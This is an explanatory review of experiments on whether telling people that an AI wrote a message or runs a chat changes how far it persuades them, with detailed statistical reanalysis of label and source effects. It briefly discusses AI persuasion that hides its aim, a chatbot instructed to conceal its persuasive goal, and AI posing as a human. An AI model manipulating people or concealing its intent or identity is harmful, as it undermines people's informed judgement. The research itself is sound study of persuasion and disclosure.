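# How disclosing AI authorship affects measured persuasion and manipulation

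## What does disclosing AI authorship mean, and why does it affect a measurement of persuasion?

Disclosing AI authorship means telling people that an AI system, not a person, wrote the message they are reading or is answering them in a conversation. Researchers study disclosure because AI systems now write political messages, health advice and charity appeals, and because some laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, require it. People may be harder to persuade when they know they are dealing with an AI. If knowing affects persuasion, a test of an AI system's persuasiveness will give different results depending on what the testers tell people about the author.

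In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling readers that an AI wrote a message changes how persuasive it is. They showed 1,601 Americans short messages about four policies, including one in favour of letting colleges pay student-athletes. One group was told that an AI wrote the message, another that a human policy expert wrote it, and a third was told nothing about the author. An AI had written every message, so apart from chance, only the statement about the author could make the groups differ.

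The label is what readers are told about who wrote a text. It may be true, false or absent, and it is distinct from both the real author and the perceived source, which is whoever the reader believes wrote the text. Readers do not always take in the label. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) showed people relationship advice under different labels, then used a manipulation check, a question that tested whether participants could recall the instructions. In the first experiment, 288 of 931 participants failed. In the second, the researchers repeated the label on every page with an icon beside it, and failures fell to 103 of 616. Researchers often drop the people who fail, but people who miss or disbelieve a label may differ from those who accept it, so the remaining groups are no longer quite random.

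An identity disclosure labels the author as an AI. An intent disclosure also describes what the AI is trying to achieve, sometimes in great detail. In the experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), one group saw a card quoting the chatbot's actual instructions, including the instruction to conceal its persuasive goal.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants state their view, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, then read a message or hold a conversation, and then state their view again. A computer randomly assigns who gets which message or label, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. A control group gets something that does not argue the point, because answers drift for reasons unrelated to the message, such as second thoughts or hearing the question twice.

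The persuasive effect is the change in the group exposed to persuasion minus the change in the control group. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Those who debated a chatbot labelled as AI lost 7.06 points of confidence in the theory, while the control group gained 0.82, so the effect was 7.88 points. Some studies have no control group and instead compare people's answers with their own earlier ones. Gallegos and colleagues did this and found an average shift of 9.74 points. Part of such a shift could be drift that would have happened anyway, but the drift should be the same under every label, so the labels can still be compared.

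An effect of 8 points is hard to interpret alone, so evaluators add a human baseline, the result that human persuaders achieve on the same task. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading AI benchmarks, gives full marks on this item only to benchmarks that report human performance and explain how they obtained it, including whether the humans were average or expert. The choice of humans can greatly change the size of the AI's lead. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and several kinds of people argued for UK policy positions in text chats, with a chat about a neutral topic as the control. Ordinary online workers moved their partners by 4.7 points and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The AI systems beat the workers by 8.2 points and the debaters by 4.6, so their lead over the debaters was little more than half their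 lead over the workers.

A human baseline is fair only if the humans and the AI face the same test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, requires developers to report any important difference between the two tests. In a persuasion test, a label disclosing AI authorship can easily be such a difference.

### Separating the label from the writing

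Y(source, label) is the average persuasive effect of a message, where *source* is the real author and *label* is who the researchers say wrote it. For example, Y(AI, "human") is the effect of an AI's message that people are told a human wrote. The *label effect* is the change in persuasion when the same AI message is labeled "AI" instead of "human": Y(AI, "AI") − Y(AI, "human"). The *source effect* is the difference in persuasion between AI and human messages when both are labeled "human": Y(AI, "human") − Y(human, "human").

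Now suppose an evaluator compares an AI with a human and is honest with everyone about who wrote what. The result is Y(AI, "AI") − Y(human, "human"), and in that comparison the author and the label change together. Subtracting Y(AI, "human") and adding it back leaves the total as it was and splits it in two:

Y(AI, "AI") − Y(human, "human") = [Y(AI, "AI") − Y(AI, "human")] + [Y(AI, "human") − Y(human, "human")]

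An example with invented numbers shows why it is useful to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label. Suppose the AI's message moves people 10 points when they know an AI wrote it and 12 when they think a human did, while the human's message, honestly labelled, moves them 8. When both messages are labelled honestly, the AI leads by 10 − 8 = 2 points. That lead combines a 4-point advantage for the AI's text (12 − 8) with a 2-point loss from the AI label (10 − 12). Reporting only the 2-point lead would understate what the same AI could do while posing as a person, and reporting only the 4-point advantage would overstate what it could do as a chatbot that people know is an AI.

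The total difference can also be split using the fourth combination, human text under an AI label. If Y(human, "AI") were 7, the AI label would lower the human text's score by 1 point, and the AI's text would score 3 points higher than the human text under that label. The total would still be 2, now split as −1 + 3. The two ways of splitting it agree only when the label changes both texts' scores by the same amount. Otherwise, the label's effect depends on whose text carries it, which statisticians call an interaction.

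Festor and colleagues filled in all four combinations. Their participants rated on a five-point scale how satisfied they would be with the advice.

| Real author | Label "human" | Label "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| AI (GPT-4) | 4.13 | 3.91 |

When both texts are labelled truthfully, the AI text is rated 0.27 higher (3.91 − 3.64). This difference combines the effect of the label with the effect of the writing. Calculated through AI text under a human label, the effects are −0.22 for the label and +0.49 for the writing. Calculated through human text under an AI label, they are −0.12 and +0.39. The effect of the writing was statistically clear, but the label effect and the interaction were not. The label effect did become significant in the second experiment, which used more prominent labels. These are ratings of advice, and Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings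 of a political message need not match how far it changes their views, but a difference in either outcome can be split in the same way.

The effects of the author and the label sometimes cancel. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) reports that AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but that people felt less heard once they realised a reply came from an AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, which reviews that experiment, AI and human replies did equally well when accurately labelled. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports a similar result for legal advice. People were more willing to act on an AI's advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know the source, but the difference disappeared when they did. Someone who tested only accurately labelled text would have seen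 no difference and might have concluded that neither the author nor the label mattered.

### What each design measures

Most experiments do not test all four combinations of source and label. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (Chang, Cai and Zhao, 2025) describes three common designs. Some researchers compare AI and human messages without naming the source, which measures the source effect. Some compare them under true labels, which measures the sum of the source and label effects. Others put different labels on the same messages, which measures only the label effect.

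Chang and colleagues varied only the label on a set of anti-smoking messages, all written by ChatGPT. Smokers read that the campaign came either from "artificial intelligence" or from a coalition of experts and creative writers. They found the experts more credible, but the label changed no other outcome. The experiment doesn't show whether ChatGPT writes anti-smoking messages as well as experts do, because it included no messages by experts. Gallegos and colleagues' study can't compare AI and human writing either, because an AI wrote all its texts. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) note in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* that labelling studies usually use only human-made material, and so cannot estimate the effect of the actual source. In studies that vary only the label, the size of the penalty for an AI label therefore doesn't show whether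 the AI writes better or worse than humans.

Comparing different texts creates the opposite problem. *Know Your Author* (2026), a study of short fiction, objects that much of the evidence for an "AI penalty" compares different human and AI works, so the effect of readers' beliefs about the author can't be separated from the effect of the works themselves. Withholding the label helps, though readers still form beliefs about who wrote the text. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, about 94% of readers thought the author was human, whether they read AI or human messages, so that comparison is close to Y(AI, "human") − Y(human, "human").

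"Source" also covers more than wording. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether their partner was an AI, so their comparison measures a source effect without a label. But their AI sent 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6). The source effect in that study therefore includes the effects of speed and length, and people may recognize a partner that fast as an AI without any label.

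An experiment can avoid most of these problems by varying source and label independently. Leung, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, showed 614 young Australians 25 AI-made advertisements and 25 from health agencies, under one of four labels. The AI-made ones scored slightly better on four of five measures, by 0.09 to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and the label had no detectable overall effect. Researchers using this design still have to choose what to compare the AI label with. Gallegos and colleagues argue that no label is the right comparison for judging a labelling law, because most proposals would leave human writing unlabelled. The "human" label is the right comparison for judging an AI against a human whom people know to be human.

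### Why theory predicts both directions

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to trust a machine's advice less than a person's, even when the machine's is just as good. If readers have this tendency, labeling a message as AI-written should make it less persuasive. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers rated advice labeled as AI-generated as less reliable and less empathic than advice labeled as human, but no harder to understand. This suggests that they were reacting more to the supposed author than to the writing. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* attributes readers' skepticism to their assumption that a machine did all the work without supervision.

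The *machine heuristic* has the opposite effect. It is a mental shortcut by which people assume that something from a machine is neutral. Ballot and colleagues cite studies in which partisan Republicans judged news and fact-checks less biased when they were credited to an AI. They add that people may feel less need to save face in front of a machine and less urge to argue back. People may also see an AI as an expert. Which shortcut has more influence could depend on the decision, since Chang and colleagues describe a "word-of-machine" effect in which people prefer a machine's recommendation on practical matters and a person's on matters of pleasure.

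On these grounds Ballot and colleagues predicted that their chatbot would do better when labelled as AI, but it did worse. People who saw the AI label found the chatbot less neutral and more threatening to their freedom than did people who thought they were debating a human. Within the AI-label group, those who held the machine heuristic more strongly did change their minds more. But the researchers measured the heuristic after the debate, so a persuasive chat may have improved people's opinion of machines, rather than a good opinion of machines making the chat more persuasive. Still, the heuristic may be real but now too rare to make the AI label increase persuasion on average.

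According to *dual-process theories*, people weigh the arguments when a topic matters to them and otherwise rely on cues such as who is speaking. A label should therefore have the most effect on readers who care little about the topic. The two experiments just described fit this prediction badly. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose little-discussed policies and found no significant label effect, while Ballot and colleagues chose a subject close to people's own health and found a large one. The studies differ in too many other ways to refute the theory, and Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result could fit it if people who care about being right treat the source as further evidence.

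According to the *persuasion knowledge model*, people who recognise an attempt to persuade them draw on what they know about persuaders' motives and tricks, and often resist. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* applies the model to health corrections and suggests that an AI's name raises doubts about expertise and accountability that a health authority's name does not. But "an AI wrote this" discloses only the author's identity, not any intent to persuade. If people resist because they recognise the attempt, disclosing intent should increase resistance more than disclosing identity does.

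### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Disclosing AI authorship affects persuasion by reasons, deception and manipulation differently. Persuasion by reasons gives people considerations that they can examine and reject. Who wrote an argument doesn't change whether it is sound, so a label ought to matter only where readers must take claims on trust. They often must. In the chats that Hackenburg and colleagues ran, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied. Deception gives people a false belief. If that belief is about the author, an honest label corrects it, but it doesn't correct any false claims in the text. Manipulation works around people's judgement, for instance by playing on guilt or by hiding what the conversation is for. When it depends on a hidden aim, it can survive disclosure intact,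 because people may know that they are talking to a machine without knowing the aim.

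## Does an AI label weaken a written message?

An honest label can correct a reader's belief about who wrote a message, but it may not make the message less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues' experiment varied only the label. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one message on each of four policies. One message argued against geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, and another argued against drug importation. The other two argued for paying college athletes and for holding social media platforms liable for what users post. The prompt asked for 100 words with two real expert sources and a real quotation, and the researchers corrected the factual errors by hand. They chose little-discussed topics because a label can only weaken a message that would otherwise persuade people.

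On 1 and 2 July 2024, researchers recruited 1,725 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and kept the 1,601 who passed an attention check. The AI label was hard to miss because people in that group read that they would receive information from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" and then picked one of ten supposed models by number. The human-label group did the same with ten supposed policy experts, and the group without a label picked a numbered message.

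Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose by 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label. After adjustment for the topic and people's starting views, the increase with the AI label was an estimated 1.04 points smaller than with the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 smaller to 0.80 larger) and 0.11 points larger than with no label (from 1.73 smaller to 1.96 larger). Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also had no detectable effect on people's confidence in their views, their ratings of the message's accuracy or their willingness to share it.

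### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, and the confidence interval shows how large it could be. In the comparison with the human label, the largest loss inside the interval is 2.89 points, or about 27% of the shift under that label. The data are therefore consistent with the AI label having no effect or removing about a quarter of the message's effect, but not with it halving the effect. In the comparison with no label, the largest loss inside the interval is smaller, at 1.73 points, or about 18% of the shift.

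An equivalence test checks whether a difference falls within a range chosen in advance as too small to matter. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports one for an AI label on a chatbot, which ruled out effects larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Gallegos and colleagues tested only for a difference, but we can roughly approximate an equivalence test from their standard error of 0.94, which gives a 90% interval of −2.59 to 0.51 points for the AI label relative to the human label. The test would have passed with a bound of 3 points, the difference they had planned their sample to detect, but failed with a bound of 2 points.

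Whether 3 points is small depends on the use. It is more than half of the 4.6-point lead that the AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment had over elite debaters, so a label effect of that size could change how an AI compares with people. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the labeling experiment, *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), goes too far when it refers to labels' "inability to affect persuasiveness", because the interval supports only the claim that labels probably don't affect it by much.

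The result also depends on whether people believed the labels. In the published paper, 92.0% of those who saw a label believed it (94.6% in the AI group and 89.3% in the human group). The preprint gave the AI group's 94.6% as the figure for both groups together. It also counted 74 disbelievers in the human group, while the published paper counts 57. Only 57 is consistent with the 86 people the researchers dropped, since the AI group had 29 disbelievers. According to the appendix to Gallegos and colleagues' preprint, people passed the check if they named the right author or if they had not wondered about the author before the researchers asked. The 29 and 57 people who failed are almost exactly the 5.4% and 10.7% not counted as believers in groups of about 534. Even the corrected figure may therefore overstate belief, because it seems to include people who had not thought about who wrote the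 message.

When the researchers dropped participants who failed the check, the AI label's estimated effect on persuasion relative to the human label became more negative, at −1.82 points (−3.74 to 0.10, p = 0.063). About three quarters of that change came from the human-label group, as the difference between the AI label and no label hardly changed. Including people who doubted the human label may have hidden a real advantage for messages that readers believe a human expert wrote. Or people who doubt that a human wrote a text may be harder to persuade in general, so removing more of them from one group biased the comparison. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

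Among older participants, scores were 3.13 points lower with the AI label than with the human label (−5.80 to −0.46, p = 0.044 after a correction for running several tests). Gallegos and colleagues found no such difference by party, education, knowledge of the topic or experience with AI. The age result needs repeating, because only one of the five characteristics tested showed a difference and its p-value was just under the usual threshold. An effect among older people is not implausible, though. The sample had an average age of about 40, and 39% used a chatbot at least once a week, so it included relatively few people to whom an AI author might have seemed strange.

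### Labels that lower ratings

Researchers who ask people to judge the text itself more often find a penalty for AI labels. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article, styled as a BBC News page, about universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work). The participants came from a panel recruited by randomly sampling addresses, which represents the public better than a panel people sign up for themselves. About half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the report, and the rest saw no label.

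The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. It lowered interest in the policy by 3.2% of the range. Support for basic income barely changed (−0.022 on a five-point scale, p = 0.616). The 95% interval calculated from those two figures runs from a loss of about 2.7% of the range to a gain of 1.6%. The label clearly affected support less than perceived accuracy, but a small loss of support remains possible here too.

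Unlike Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, this one can't show how far the article changed anyone's mind, because everyone read some version of it and Wang and colleagues asked about support only afterwards. If the article persuaded no one, there was no persuasive effect for the label to weaken.

The two experiments also differ on perceived accuracy. Gallegos and colleagues' participants rated the messages 63.5 out of 100 for accuracy with the AI label and 63.9 without one. Their standard errors make a drop of more than about 2.7 points unlikely, while the drop in the British experiment was 4.1% of the scale. Familiarity with AI may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues gave half their participants a short introduction to generative AI before the article, and this made the label less damaging, contrary to their prediction. From the published estimates, the label lowered perceived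 accuracy by roughly 0.24 points among people who had not read the introduction and by about 0.08 among those who had. Wang and colleagues suggest that the introduction made AI writing seem more normal. In mid-2024, 53% of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure. The Americans on Prolific were probably more used to it, and their label also called the AI an expert.

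Wang and colleagues' accuracy result is in line with earlier work. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports the same kind of distrust for labeled headlines, even when they were true or written by people. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2024), in *The Effects of Assumed AI vs. Human Authorship*, gave readers a GPT-written text and found that crediting it to an AI instead of a human lowered the message's credibility by 0.36 standard deviations (conventionally a small to medium effect) and the author's credibility by 0.24.

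### Why ratings can fall while attitudes hold

Readers asked to rate a text's accuracy can reasonably use its authorship as a clue. But if they are asked whether colleges should pay athletes, they are judging a policy rather than the text, and they can accept an argument they find good while doubting the machine that wrote it.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* comes closest to showing directly that people can trust AI less and still be influenced by an AI-written text. In two experiments with 1,223 people in total, participants read a misleading AI-generated article and then answered questions that tested whether they relied on it in their reasoning. The article influenced them whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Some participants had first read an explanation of why AI text can mislead, including that AI systems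 sometimes fabricate information. The explanation lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning, whereas correcting the article's claims did. In discussing its first experiment, the paper distinguishes general trust in AI from reliance on a particular AI text, even if the two are related.

Another explanation, from Wang and colleagues, is that support for a policy reflects long-standing political views that one article cannot shift. That may be true of basic income, but it can't explain the American result, because Gallegos and colleagues chose topics on which people had weak views, and those views shifted by nearly 10 points.

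The label may also reduce persuasion along with accuracy ratings, but by too little to detect. Suppose that a message persuades in proportion to how accurate people think it is. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the average accuracy rating was about 64. A label that lowered it by 4 points, as in Britain, would cut it by about 6%, which would reduce the 9.74-point shift in attitudes by about 0.6 points. Detecting a difference that small with 80% power would take nearly 29,000 participants, about eighteen times as many as the experiment had. Proportionality is only an illustrative assumption, but under it one modest loss of trust could produce both a clear drop in ratings and a null result for attitudes.

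Some researchers do report that a label weakens persuasion. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes three studies by Ji and Zhang of messages correcting health misinformation. Readers found the AI's corrections stronger than human ones in emotion and logic but found the source less credible, and an "AI-written" label made the corrections less persuasive. Strong arguments partly offset the label's effect. Gallegos and colleagues suggest something similar about their own messages, which were short, factual and full of named experts. They expect a label to reduce persuasion more when an AI imitates a more personal, human way of arguing.

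Evidence from other kinds of content gives that expectation some support. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) asked 261 Japanese participants to rate the supposed author of a text, told them that an AI had generated or edited some percentage of it, and then asked them to rate the author again. The texts ranged from encyclopedia entries to letters of thanks, and GPT-4o had written all of them. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, care and competence generally fell, most of all for social and personal writing. A letter to a friend in hospital is partly a sign that the writer took the trouble to write it, and the disclosure removes that sign. Asking the same questions before and after a disclosure encourages people to change their answers, so the differences between kinds of writing are more informative than the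 size of the drop. The ratings also measure opinions of the author, not changes of view on an issue.

Labels on AI-generated images do change what people believe. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that they lowered belief in the central claims of social media posts by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. An image often persuades by serving as evidence that something happened, and it no longer does so if an AI made it. A real statistic cited in a text is still evidence after readers learn who wrote the text. If this explanation is right, labels should have the largest effect when a message relies on its author or origin to persuade, as personal testimony does. No one has yet tested this by putting the same labels on testimonies and factual arguments and measuring attitudes after each.

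### Labels that readers overlook

A label can also fail because people don't see it. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 German adults a short nutrition text written by ChatGPT. About half got a version with a sentence directly below the text identifying ChatGPT as the author, and the rest got no source information. Trust, interest and the intention to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the groups.

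But of the 383 people who were shown the note, only 159 (41.5%) later said that the text had named a source, and only 135 (35%) identified that source as ChatGPT or an AI. Some of the 159 may have been guessing, because 6.9% of the people who saw no note also reported a source. The note was a plain line after the content, similar to the labels on many websites, and these participants had already passed two attention checks.

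If a label affects only the people who notice it, the null result hides most of its effect by averaging over everyone. Trust was 0.14 standard deviations lower in the group with the note (interval from 0.28 lower to 0.01 higher). If the 35% who could name the AI accounted for all of that drop, their trust would have been about 0.4 standard deviations lower, close to what Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle found for the credibility of a message. But the true figure could as easily be zero. Some people may also have noticed the note and forgotten it by the time König and colleagues asked, which would spread the same drop over more people. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about the effect of a small note under a text than about the effect of knowing that an AI wrote it.

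People who noticed the note were less willing to share the text than those who missed it, at 3.34 against 3.83 on a seven-point scale. At least part of this gap probably reflects who notices labels, or chance. People with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to identify the AI, and they may also be pickier about what they share. Those who missed the note were also more willing to share than the group shown no note, which averaged 3.61, and a note they overlooked can hardly have caused that difference.

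Labels also get lost when people pass information on, so an AI's advice can reach someone through a friend without the label. König and colleagues asked participants to summarise the text in a message to a friend. Of the 569 who did, 17 mentioned AI, four of them to refuse or express doubt. About half of the 569 had never seen the label, but even if all 17 had seen it, only about 6% of those who saw it passed it on.

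Gallegos and colleagues' participants had to choose a numbered AI model before reading, so inattention can't explain their null result in the same way. Their experiment estimates the effect of a prominent label on people who have noticed it, while König and colleagues' estimates the effect of a small label on readers whether or not they notice it.

### Pooled evidence, and which human the AI is up against

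Pooled estimates from many experiments mix several questions. Averages over studies of labelled news and marketing tend to show a small penalty for the AI label, but results differ so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to what a label will do in a new setting. Most of the outcomes are also ratings. An earlier meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, summarised by Chang and colleagues, did include attitudes and behaviour, and covered 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. It found that AI and human communicators did not differ in their effect on perceptions, attitudes or actual behaviour, although AI did less to change what people intended to do. The meta-analysis compared communicators rather than labels on the same text, so source and label effects could have cancelled out.

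Few experiments have measured the effect of disclosure separately. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, a systematic review of research on journalism, found ten studies that dealt with disclosure. Many of the experiments changed the stated author and the disclosure together.

Studies also compare the AI label with different human labels, which may explain some of the disagreement. In *Artificial Influence?* (2025), Natasha Goel and colleagues recruited 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. Everyone in the treatment groups discussed the belief with ChatGPT in a short written chat, but the researchers told some that they were talking to ChatGPT, others that they were talking to an expert on the topic, and others that they were talking to a fellow survey participant who disagreed with them. People became less certain of the belief under every label,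 and 29% switched to the accurate alternative. The expert label reduced certainty more than the fellow-participant label did, but the ChatGPT label did not.

Goel and colleagues conclude that human experts have the stronger appeal. Their comparisons with the fellow participant make that likely but don't prove that the expert label was more persuasive than the ChatGPT label. One label can differ significantly from the fellow-participant label, and the other not, without the two differing significantly from each other. Being human brought no detectable advantage by itself, since people who thought they were talking to an ordinary person were not significantly easier or harder to persuade than people who knew it was ChatGPT. Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, takes this as a sign that the content may matter more than its supposed author. She also warns that if trust in AI falls,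 people who use it to persuade will have more reason to put a human name on its messages.

The written studies point weakly in the same direction. *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?*, by Beckmann, Link and Bachl, tested arguments for vaccination in an experiment with 1,029 people. König and colleagues report that an expert label led to better evaluations than either an AI label or no source. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the human expert label gained 1.16 points over no label (−0.69 to 3.00), while the AI label gained 0.11. The 1.04-point difference between the two labels could be chance. If it is real, the apparent penalty for the AI label is mostly a bonus for the human expert, and it could disappear if the human label named an ordinary person. Gallegos and colleagues described both the AI and the human as experts, but they note that readers may give the word more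 weight when it describes a human.

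## In a live conversation, does it matter whether the persuader is called an AI or a human?

A conversation gives people more time than a short message does to form an impression of the persuader, and what they believe about their partner can change their replies. Two experiments used nearly the same method to test whether the partner's stated identity matters, and got conflicting results.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. People who named none described another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Participants rated their confidence in the belief from 0 to 100 before and after a two-round chat with GPT-4o, which had instructions to lower it. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others an "expert",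 and had GPT-4o write in either a neutral or a more human style. Across 955 people, confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference (every p-value was above 0.25).

Ballot and colleagues adapted the same procedure to COVID-19 conspiracy theories, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 debating participants for three rounds. Confidence in the theories fell by 12.94 points under the human label and 7.06 under the AI label. Relative to the control group, the effects were 13.76 and 7.88 points, a gap of 5.88 points or 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 2.58 to 9.17 points). After the debate, 18% of the human-label group and 12% of the AI-label group had dropped below the midpoint of the scale, from belief to doubt, but the difference on this coarser measure could be chance (p = 0.13).

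### How far apart the two results are

Boissin and colleagues support their null result with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models account for the data. It favours a model without the label or the style by about 518,000 to 1. That model leaves out six terms: the label, the style and four interactions. If the evidence is spread evenly over the six, the ratio is about 9 to 1 for each, which is only moderate evidence that the label had no effect.

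The Bayes factor also doesn't show how large an effect the experiment could have missed. We can estimate this roughly by assuming that people's answers varied about as much as in Ballot and colleagues' experiment. With 955 people, a p-value just above 0.25 would then be compatible with a label effect of nearly 4 points. Ballot and colleagues' interval starts at 2.58 points, so a true difference of about 3 points would fit both experiments, and part of the disagreement may be chance.

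### What happens when researchers remove people who doubt the label

Ballot and colleagues' gap also depends on whom they counted. As the data came in, they removed and replaced 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. The final human-label group had 182 people, so they had removed about a third of the 269 who would otherwise have been in it. This high rate is unsurprising because they had recruited only people who had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception. They removed nobody from the AI-label group for such doubts, because those participants had been told the truth.

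Removing doubters from one group can create a difference between groups even if the label has no effect. Suppose a third of people are suspicious by nature, and random assignment puts about the same share of them in each group. Suspicious people who are told their partner is human say they doubt it, and the researchers drop them. Those who are told their partner is an AI have nothing to doubt, so they stay. If suspicious people are also harder to persuade, dropping them raises the average change in the human-label group but not in the AI-label group.

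The chatbot's instructions probably made this sorting stronger. For ethical reasons, Ballot and colleagues told it to say it was a chatbot if anyone asked. The participants most inclined to challenge their partner were therefore the most likely to learn this and be dropped.

The size of this bias depends on how far the 87 changed their minds, which the article doesn't report. The table shows what the result would be if they were included, under four assumptions. The last column estimates the effect on people who believed the human label by dividing the gap by 68%, the share of the group that stayed in the analysis. This assumes that doubters reacted as they would have to an AI label.

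| Assumed average fall in confidence among the 87 | Average fall in the whole human-label group | Gap to the AI-label group | Effect on people who believed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 8.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 3.5 | 9.9 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 7.1 (same as the AI-label group) | 11.0 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| 12.9 (same as the people kept) | 12.9 | 5.9 | 8.7 |

If the doubters didn't change their minds, the published gap of 5.88 points is more than twice the true effect on believers. If they changed as much as the average person in the AI-label group, the published gap is about right, and if they changed more than that, it is too small. The gap would disappear only if the 87 doubters had finished the debate about 5 points more confident in the conspiracy theory than they began it. The exclusion could therefore have inflated the effect considerably, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

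Ballot and colleagues compared the people they dropped with those they kept. The two groups had similar ages, education and initial confidence in the theory. They differed in gender, but the label effect remained significant after adjusting for it. These checks make some explanations less likely, but none measures how easily a person changes their mind, which is the characteristic that would cause the bias. The other robustness checks use different standard errors, adjust for starting confidence, or drop inattentive people (which widens the gap to 6.5 points). They can't detect the bias either, because they all leave out the 87 dropped people. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that they may have kept only the people most open to being fooled.

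The final human-label group was also 3.6 years younger on average (41.1 against 44.7), a difference that chance would rarely produce. The removals don't explain it, because the people dropped were about as old as those kept. The replacements might, since most of them presumably joined the human-label group to make the two groups almost equal in size. Age alone can't explain the gap in persuasion, because each year of age would have to account for about 1.6 points. But the age difference is a reason to doubt that the groups differed only in the label.

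Boissin and colleagues' main analysis included people who suspected their partner was an AI. In answers to an open question at the end, 45% of the "expert" group clearly referred to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and 34% wrote too little to tell. Those who suspected an AI changed their minds about as much as those who thought they had talked to a human, and excluding them made no difference to the result. If the doubters Ballot and colleagues excluded were similar, leaving them out did little harm. But people form these suspicions during the conversation, and a convincing or irritating argument could itself cause them. Boissin and colleagues give the same warning about analyses that group people by something measured after the treatment.

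The problem also appeared, on a smaller scale, in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment with written messages. Excluding participants who disbelieved the label, most of whom were in the human-label group, increased the apparent penalty for the AI label. One advantage of the design Hackenburg and colleagues used to compare AI with real human persuaders is that it makes no claim about the partner, so there are no disbelievers to exclude.

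### People who leave before the end

Boissin and colleagues' study had a different dropout imbalance, with 47.5% of participants in the "expert" group leaving before finishing, compared with 42.7% in the AI group. If those who left were the hardest to persuade, the expert label would appear more persuasive than it was. If they were the easiest to persuade, the data could hide a real advantage for the expert label.

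The researchers reran the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and again found no significant difference. This is a strict test of a claimed effect but a lenient one of a null result, because counting almost half of each group as zero shrinks any real difference between the labels by about half and makes it harder to detect.

### Why the experiments might really disagree

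Ballot and colleagues think health made the difference. People are often more wary of machines when the stakes are high, and beliefs about a pandemic affect people's safety in a way that many conspiracy theories don't. Results from political conversations fit this explanation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compares political chatbots that identified as human with ones that identified as AI. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 scale points (standard error 0.033) immediately after the chat and 0.018 (standard error 0.038) five weeks later.

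But neither Boissin and colleagues nor Ballot and colleagues tested the same label on both health and non-health topics, and the two studies differed in participants as well as topic. Ballot and colleagues recruited only people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. These people may distrust AI companies as they distrust other large institutions. If so, they might resist a chatbot on any subject.

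They also suggest that opinions of chatbots worsened between the two experiments, through bad experiences, negative news and concern about manipulation. That would be worrying for evaluators, because results about labels would go out of date quickly. However, there is little sign of such a general shift. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, published in the same month as Ballot and colleagues' article, reports that a chatbot was as persuasive with an AI notice as without one. That comparison didn't include a human label, so it can't rule out that people have come to prefer humans more strongly.

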